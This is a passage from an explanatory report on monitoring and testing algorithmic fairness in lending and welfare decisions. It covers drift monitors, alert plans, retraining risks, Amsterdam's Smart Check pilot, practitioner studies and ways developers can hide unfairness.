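| Cumulative sum above 0.2 | More than 5 years | 6 weeks |

For this lender, a cumulative sum with a limit of 0.2 detects the larger gap about as quickly as the interval rule, with far fewer false alarms. A lender with more applications would have less noise and could use a lower limit.

Narla tested the monitor only on a simulated shift, not on drift in a real system. Narla corrected 21 pairs of model and dataset with group-specific thresholds, then moved each gap in a straight line 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor flagged nine pairs within two steps of deployment because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1, which a release gate should have caught. The monitor flagged five more pairs, all from the same law school data, seven or eight steps into the shift, and never flagged the other seven. The gap in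 one of those seven rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, but too late for enough excess to accumulate to trigger a flag. These results confirm that the arithmetic works, but real weekly figures fluctuate much more than a straight line.

The limit may also need tuning for each population. Roy and colleagues ran a cumulative-sum monitor on their synthetic patients and found that false alarms and missed shifts depended far more on which random sample of patients the monitor followed than on the disease. A limit tuned on one sample didn't transfer to another. The lender should therefore test its limit on data from several past periods before relying on it.

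AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, and its *Clarify availability change* advises calculating the same measures in one's own scheduled pipeline. Model Monitor, the related service for monitoring live models, closed to new customers on the same date, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. A lender that builds its own replacement should reproduce Clarify's confidence intervals as well as its measures.

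### Monitors with statistical guarantees

Running an ordinary significance test every week makes false alarms more likely, just as testing many groups at once does. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a fair flow has a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that correcting for the repetition makes the tests much worse at finding real changes.

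*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that allows continuous checking. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that a lender favours group A. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, the gambler stakes 20% of the money. If only the applicant from A gets a loan, the money grows by 20%, and if only the applicant from B does, it shrinks by 20%. When the selection rates are equal, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence of a gap, however often anyone checks. In the actual method, the stake changes as results come in, and the bet can favour either group.

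Chugg and colleagues tested this on credit-default, census and insurance data. It usually detected unfair models sooner than repeated ordinary tests with a similar false-alarm rate, and its guarantee still held when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. But it may miss a gap that opens and then closes.

The guarantee slows detection when the lender tolerates small gaps. With a tolerance of 10 points, the test would take about 14 weeks to detect a 15-point gap at the invented lender, even with the best possible stake. Comparing each applicant from B with the average of four from A would cut this to about nine weeks. The cumulative sum takes three to six weeks, but there is no limit on how many false alarms it may eventually raise.

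Other monitors report a range for the gap between groups after every decision. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any one moment from a wider range that has a 95% chance of containing it at every moment. After 1,000 applicants from each group, the paper's formulas give margins of about 9 percentage points for the first range and 19 for the second. A lender that watches continuously and acts on the worst reading needs the wider range. The paper's monitors update in less than a millisecond, but the proofs assume that the system's behaviour stays the same, so the monitors are better suited to measuring a stable system than to detecting drift.

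FairMon, which Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present as a monitoring tool for high-stakes decisions, makes such rules short enough for non-specialists to read. A version for the lender might be:

```
trigger abs(offer.prob(given: group_a, over: 28d)
          - offer.prob(given: group_b, over: 28d)) > 0.1
```

Without the 28-day window, the tool would use the whole history, and a gap that rose to 15 points for ten weeks after 100 weeks at 5 points would appear as 5.9 points. Baumeister and colleagues tried FairMon on the Google Play Store's content-moderation decisions from December 2025. Software handled over 90% of cases in English and Italian throughout the month. In German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, a pattern that a monthly average would have hidden.

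### Responding to an alert

An alert is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. The lender could add a plan like this invented one to FAIR-01:

```yaml
live_alerts:
  - signal: missing values or group shares outside normal range
    tell: on-call engineer, within an hour
    do: restore the last good data feed, hold affected cases
  - signal: cumulative sum above 0.2
    tell: head of lending and fair-lending officer, same day
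    do: find the component, test recent applications
  - signal: impact ratio confirmed below 0.80
    tell: fair-lending officer, who decides within two days
    do: roll back if an earlier version does better
  - signal: decisions change with sex or group alone
    tell: everyone above, at once
    do: stop automated refusals
```

FAIR-01 normally runs on the latest 10,000 applications, which cover about 20 weeks and would dilute the effect of a recent change. The engineers should also test the applications received since the sum began to rise. That period will tend to look worse than it is because they chose it for its bad results, so they should confirm the gap on the next few weeks' applications if they can wait.

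Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if a newer version caused the problem. If the applicants have changed instead, the old model may treat them worse, so the lender should first replay recent applications through both versions. Huang and colleagues recommend storing the bias correction with the other components so that the lender can restore the whole system quickly. They also warn that old versions become harder to keep compatible. For example, an earlier model may need a field that the supplier no longer provides.

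Stopping all automated decisions would require the lender to review 500 applications a week by hand, which would take 167 hours at 20 minutes per file. Stopping only the automated refusals would reduce this to about 258 files, or 86 hours, and successful applicants would still get a quick answer. Manual review can have its own gap, as the earlier override figures showed, so the lender has to keep measuring. There seems to be no accepted rule for when to stop automated decisions. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022), which concerns medical AI, says that researchers and policymakers still have to determine whether and when a change in fairness justifies pausing a tool.

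Fixing the system doesn't help people it has already refused. In the address example, the fault would wrongly reject about 19 people a week, 11 from group A and 8 from group B. The lender should use its logs to find them and decide their applications again.

### Why automatic retraining can make matters worse

Many teams respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data, often automatically. If a faulty data feed caused the drift, the new model will learn from the faulty data. If the lender's own refusals caused it, the new data will still lack outcomes for the applicants who were refused.

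In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied how model updates affected fairness over a decade. They trained models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed about 1.57 million later operations. Software adjusted a copy of each model whenever its predictions became less accurate for patients overall, which happened between two and six times per model. Fairness gaps by race and sex changed over time with and without these updates. When a gap was already changing, an update sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gap further. The study shows that updates triggered by overall accuracy can't be relied on to protect each group. It doesn't show what full retraining would have done, because the updates only recalibrated the predictions.

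Another risk is that a model may reduce bias in one area but not in another. Cook County's new machine-learning model removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes in Chicago in 2021, but produced no detectable improvement in the southern suburbs in 2023. Part of the bias in the suburbs had already gone. The model was also trained on data from a housing boom, which then stalled in the suburban neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest, so its new values there were too high. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the model's values were too low. Liu's evidence for these errors is direct, but the explanation of why overall accuracy didn't improve in the southern suburbs relies partly on reconstructed models.

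Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether an outside auditor can keep up with an owner who changes the model. The owner tells the auditor which family of models it may switch to, and the auditor looks for those that would keep the same demographic parity difference. The auditor needs more decisions when the family can produce more varied group outcomes, and the task is impossible for families of unlimited complexity. For just 20 possible models, one of their formulas gives about 58,000 decisions to guarantee an error below 5 points with 95% confidence. In tests with only 1,000 decisions, the typical error was 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 on student data. The approach preserves the existing gap, even if it is too large, and doesn't cover changes in the applicants.

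The lender has an easier task because it can run both versions itself. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare an updated model with a frozen copy of the original on the same cases. Suppose the gap was 8 points at launch and is now 10, but the frozen copy would have a gap of 12 on today's applicants. The update then reduced the gap by 2 points, although comparing only the launch and current figures would suggest that it increased the gap. For error rates, they found that the reliability of the comparison with the frozen copy can depend on the choice of confidence interval. Some intervals got the direction of the change right but often missed its true size. They advise setting a margin for what counts as an improvement and reporting each group's results separately. The lender can do both at the release gate, which a retrained model should have to pass like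 any other new version.

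## Where fairness by design falls short

Amsterdam tried something close to fairness by design with Smart Check, a model it began developing in 2019 to screen welfare applications and pick out the ones staff should investigate. The city chose a fairness measure, tested the model, corrected it, then tried it on live cases. It abandoned the project in 2023 because the live results were biased and the model did no better than city staff.

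Dutch officials had good reason to be careful because the national government had used risk profiles to look for childcare-benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts. Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations of applicants. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of cases.

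### How Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected characteristic, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement, so the model could learn any prejudice the staff had.

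For its fairness measure, the city chose the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. (A "positive" here is a flag, so a false positive harms the applicant, unlike in the lending examples.) The aim was to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the system with the city's help, published these results for the first model:

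| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% | Dutch |

The second row shows the city's measure. By the measure in the last row, the model was harsher on Dutch applicants, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city rejected that measure because it considered it too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

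The city's measure also has a weakness. The figures imply that 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch applicants. If the city had achieved its goal exactly by reducing the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

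The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. This largely closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The gap between parents and other applicants widened. The city didn't notice this because its bias analysis didn't cover parental status.

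In internal tests, the corrected model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last edited in September 2025, the city still says that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city doesn't mention there what happened in the pilot.

### What went wrong in the pilot

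From June to August 2023, by Lighthouse's dates, the city used Smart Check to screen nearly 1,600 incoming applications. The bias reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and also wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations rose, although the project was meant to reduce them, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look.

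Lighthouse thinks the model's threshold for flagging people, a score of 0.56, was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose half of the training cases needed investigation but only 7% of ordinary applications do, and the two groups are otherwise alike. An ordinary applicant with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. To flag only people with at least an even chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93.

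A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the bias. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The reweighting corrected a pattern in past investigations that may not have existed among ordinary applicants. If it didn't, the correction would have pushed the model too far the other way.

Chance may also have contributed to the reversal. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of them overall, a 22% relative difference between the sexes would be about 3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The city had other reasons to stop, but the reversal is weaker evidence than it first appears.

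The pilot's design made the results harder to interpret. According to Lighthouse, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. A shadow deployment, with caseworkers still making the decisions, would have allowed the comparison without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes.

### Did the approach fail or work?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the project was wrong from the start. He told reporters that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In this view, careful testing gave officials false confidence. The project continued to a pilot on real people because the corrected model had passed the city's fairness test.

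The more favourable reading is that the tests worked. The city found the first model's bias before it affected anyone, checked again under live conditions, and stopped within months. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

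Both readings are partly right, but about different stages. The tests before release failed because their data was too unlike ordinary applications to predict what the model would do, while the live measurements worked. Even without any bias, Smart Check would have been a failure, since it increased investigations and found problems no more reliably than staff did. The case is therefore a poor test of whether fairness by design can make an otherwise good model fair.

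Stopping the pilot didn't make the welfare system fair either. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found their decisions to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the decision "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

One city is not enough to generalise much from. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how such systems behave once organisations use them.

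### What developers do in practice

Most teams seem to test far less than Amsterdam did. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people who build or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. The recruitment messages didn't mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Three participants used explicit fairness measures such as demographic parity. Eleven relied on ordinary performance figures such as accuracy, which can look good overall while the model performs badly for one group. One participant at first thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

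Boufaied and colleagues also asked what happened when fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines. Sixteen participants left fairness out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable, and four put it first. One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". These proportions may not apply to lenders, because only three participants worked in banking or finance. Many of the others worked on telecommunications, satellite images or computer vision, where developers may face less legal pressure to compare groups of people.

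A second interview study, *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why testing is so limited. It draws on interviews in June and July 2024 with 22 people at one large South American software company, who worked on four AI projects, including facial recognition and a sign-language translator. Teams improvised their fairness tests. Data scientists and programmers ran most of them, while professional testers mainly suggested scenarios. Participants said that a lack of data about minority groups, a lack of suitable tools, and pressure to deliver quickly limited their testing. Several said they hadn't thoroughly tested how their models would respond to a large change in the data, which is the kind of test Smart Check needed. The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, and a study of one company can't show how common these problems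 are.

Published advice has similar gaps. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* reviewed 65 guidelines, reports and articles collected through web searches in July 2025, and found far more text on model training than on fairness testing. Only 14 excerpts dealt with requirements and policy, and 31 with monitoring. Problems with data were named as a cause of unfairness in 112 excerpts, and wider social inequality in seven. These counts reflect what organisations write about, which may differ from what they do.

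*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public GitHub repositories that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries, such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. About 71% of the projects were tutorials or experiments, and only 60 addressed a real problem, such as credit approval or how long patients stay in hospital.

Of those 60, five in six used only basic functions, such as counting false positives, from which a developer could build a fairness measure. One in six directly applied a measure that compares groups. None used the libraries' measures for individuals or for subgroups such as Black women. Das and colleagues also read 4,212 posts on the libraries' discussion pages and found that users struggled to work out what fairness meant in their situation.

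A project can import a fairness library without testing for fairness. In one repository, the developer used the library only to convert data from one format to another. On the other hand, companies keep most of their code private, so a bank with thorough fairness tests wouldn't appear in the study.

None of these four studies compared the decisions of systems that developers had tested for fairness with the decisions of systems they hadn't. The studies are good evidence that fairness testing is uncommon, but they can't show how much difference it would make.

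### Whether the system should exist

A system can pass every fairness test and still be the wrong answer to a problem, because the tests compare versions of a system that somebody has already decided to build. In 2019 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four colleagues described a "solutionism trap", in which people fail to consider that the best answer may not involve technology.

From autumn 2021, Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate". The city had removed some inputs at the council's request, including age, but it continued the experiment. A 2024 notice about Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme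 Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" without mentioning that it wanted the project stopped.

No measure of the gap between groups could have settled that disagreement. Suppose one system wrongly investigates 15% of people in every group, while another wrongly investigates 1% of group A and 2% of group B. Both groups are much better off with the second system, even though it wrongly investigates group B at twice the rate of group A and the first has no gap. Similarly, a lender could offer ruinously expensive loans to both groups at equal rates and pass FAIR-01.

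Courts can stop a system over objections, such as privacy, that equal error rates across groups would not answer. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. As *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains, the court found that the legislation behind SyRI failed to strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy.

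A fairness requirement can address part of this problem. The lender could cap the rate of wrongful refusals for everyone and include "no model" among the alternatives it has to consider. FAIR-01 currently requires 20 candidates, all of them models. Deciding without a model isn't automatically fairer, as Amsterdam's caseworkers show.

It is harder to settle who decides which algorithm to build. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build one to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Elected councillors, unlike an engineer working on Smart Check, could have made that choice, but they learned about the project only in March 2023, after years of work and just before the pilot was due to start.

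### Choosing a test that the model passes

A developer who wants to hide unfairness can do so in many ways. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this practice to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. The paper describes two forms of fairness hacking, and the earlier examples of the lender show how easy both would be.

One form keeps the measure but changes which groups the test covers. In the earlier example where selection rates were 30% for men and 70% for women in group B, testing combinations of group and sex gives an impact ratio of 0.43. A developer who deletes "group x sex" from the list gets 1.00. The other form looks for a measure that the model passes. The lender's first credit model fails demographic parity and predictive parity but satisfies equalized odds, so a developer could report only equalized odds.

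Developers can also choose test data that favors their model. A developer who divides 10,000 applications into five random samples and reports only the best result gets five attempts to pass the release gate. If the true selection rates are 50% and 39%, an impact ratio of 0.78, the chance that at least one sample reaches 0.80 is about 89%.

These choices can also distort a result when nobody intends to cheat. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) used a model that predicts who has public health insurance to show that evaluation choices alone can give the same model very different fairness scores. The paper proposes multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. The lender might have six choices, such as which applications count as complete and whether to estimate group labels by cut-off or weighting. With two options for each, there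 would be 64 results. The lender can be fairly confident if the flow passes in 60 of them, but if it passes in only 20, the outcome depends on which choices the lender makes.

Fixing the groups, measure and data before training, as FAIR-01 does, prevents most of this. It works less well against someone who picks a convenient measure when writing the requirement. *Fairness Hacking* presents existing remedies for p-hacking as useful against changes to the groups, but describes countermeasures against picking a convenient measure as still at an early stage. The lender can at least publish its reasons for choosing a measure and report the others alongside it.

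Outsiders can also rerun the tests. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists its applicants' records, so the journalists sent their code to the city, whose staff ran it and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the newsroom knew of. But Lighthouse had to trust that the city's numbers were genuine, although nothing suggested otherwise. The city also couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report. A record of the data, code and random seeds behind each result would have avoided that problem.

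### Applicants who learn the rules

Applicants can also respond to a correction. If a lender used a lower approval threshold for group B, someone in group A who just missed the higher threshold would gain by claiming to belong to group B. FAIR-01 gives applicants no such incentive, because it uses group labels only for testing and they never affect a decision.

Corrections that apply to everyone can still go wrong. Suppose the lender starts treating a missing income as "not stated" so that it no longer loses these applicants, many of whom are in group B. At first there are 1,000 of them, of whom 75% would repay, and the lender approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. Then 500 people with low incomes, of whom 55% would repay, learn that they are more likely to be approved if they leave the box blank. The combined group's repayment rate falls to 68%, so when the lender retrains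 the model, it may refuse people with no stated income, including those the correction was meant to help.

Huang and colleagues raised the risk of gaming, but there seems to be little evidence of how often it happens in lending. It makes sense for lenders to check. A sudden rise in blank incomes after a release would show up in the daily count of missing values, and staff could then ask a sample of those applicants for proof of income.

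### Groups that nobody recorded

A group test can detect a disparity only between groups that someone thought to compare. Amsterdam missed Smart Check's bias against parents because no one had thought to compare them with non-parents.

De Zwart warned the city that reweighting by nationality might still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Testing every combination wouldn't have been practical, because the five characteristics Lighthouse examined would already divide the pilot's applicants into at least 32 groups averaging about 50 people, too few for a reliable result.

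One response is to let software look for groups that get unusual results. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses an "unsupervised" bias detection tool, which doesn't need anyone to name the groups in advance. Such a tool could have pointed to parents if the other data contained signs of parenthood, such as household size. But somebody still has to work out who the people in an unusual cluster are and whether there is a good reason for their results. When a tool searches many clusters, some will also look unusual by chance, so the lender should confirm each finding on new applications.

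Some people never enter the data. If people in group B hear that the lender usually refuses applicants like them and stop applying, the selection rate among those who still apply may even rise. The lender would have to compare its applicants with the local population to notice who is missing.

### Cost and incentives

Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Many organisations could not afford to spend that much on one model, and the costs are hard to reduce because manual reviews, group labels and large test samples all take time or money. Even if a small lender pays for all of these, it may have too few applicants to get a clear result.

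Money also affects whether anyone acts on the tests. The data science manager in Boufaied and colleagues' interviews used more fairness measures than any other participant the paper quotes, including demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, but was still one of the 16 who left fairness out when it conflicted with other goals. The manager put deadlines first and said that fairness would lose priority unless it was "explicitly framed as a product requirement". That supports writing a requirement like FAIR-01, but a written rule does little if nobody follows it, which Massachusetts alleged was the case at the student-loan company Earnest.

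In Amsterdam, an elected official made the final decision, not the people who built the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later told the city council that he would have found a biased pilot "very difficult to justify". He had to answer to councillors, and journalists already had the model's code. A private lender usually faces much less scrutiny, so it depends more on the independence of its fair-lending officer.

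Even an independent officer works for a company that loses money when a release is delayed. Suppose a new version of the lender's decision flow would earn an extra $50,000 a month but fails FAIR-01. The lender loses that $50,000 for each month it delays, while releasing the new version would mainly harm the applicants it wrongly refuses. A settlement the size of Earnest's $2.5 million would cost more than four years of delay. But if the lender sees only a 2% chance of such a case, the expected cost is $50,000, the same as one month's delay. Since July 2026, lenders outside the mortgage market have had reason to think the chance of a federal case is even lower.
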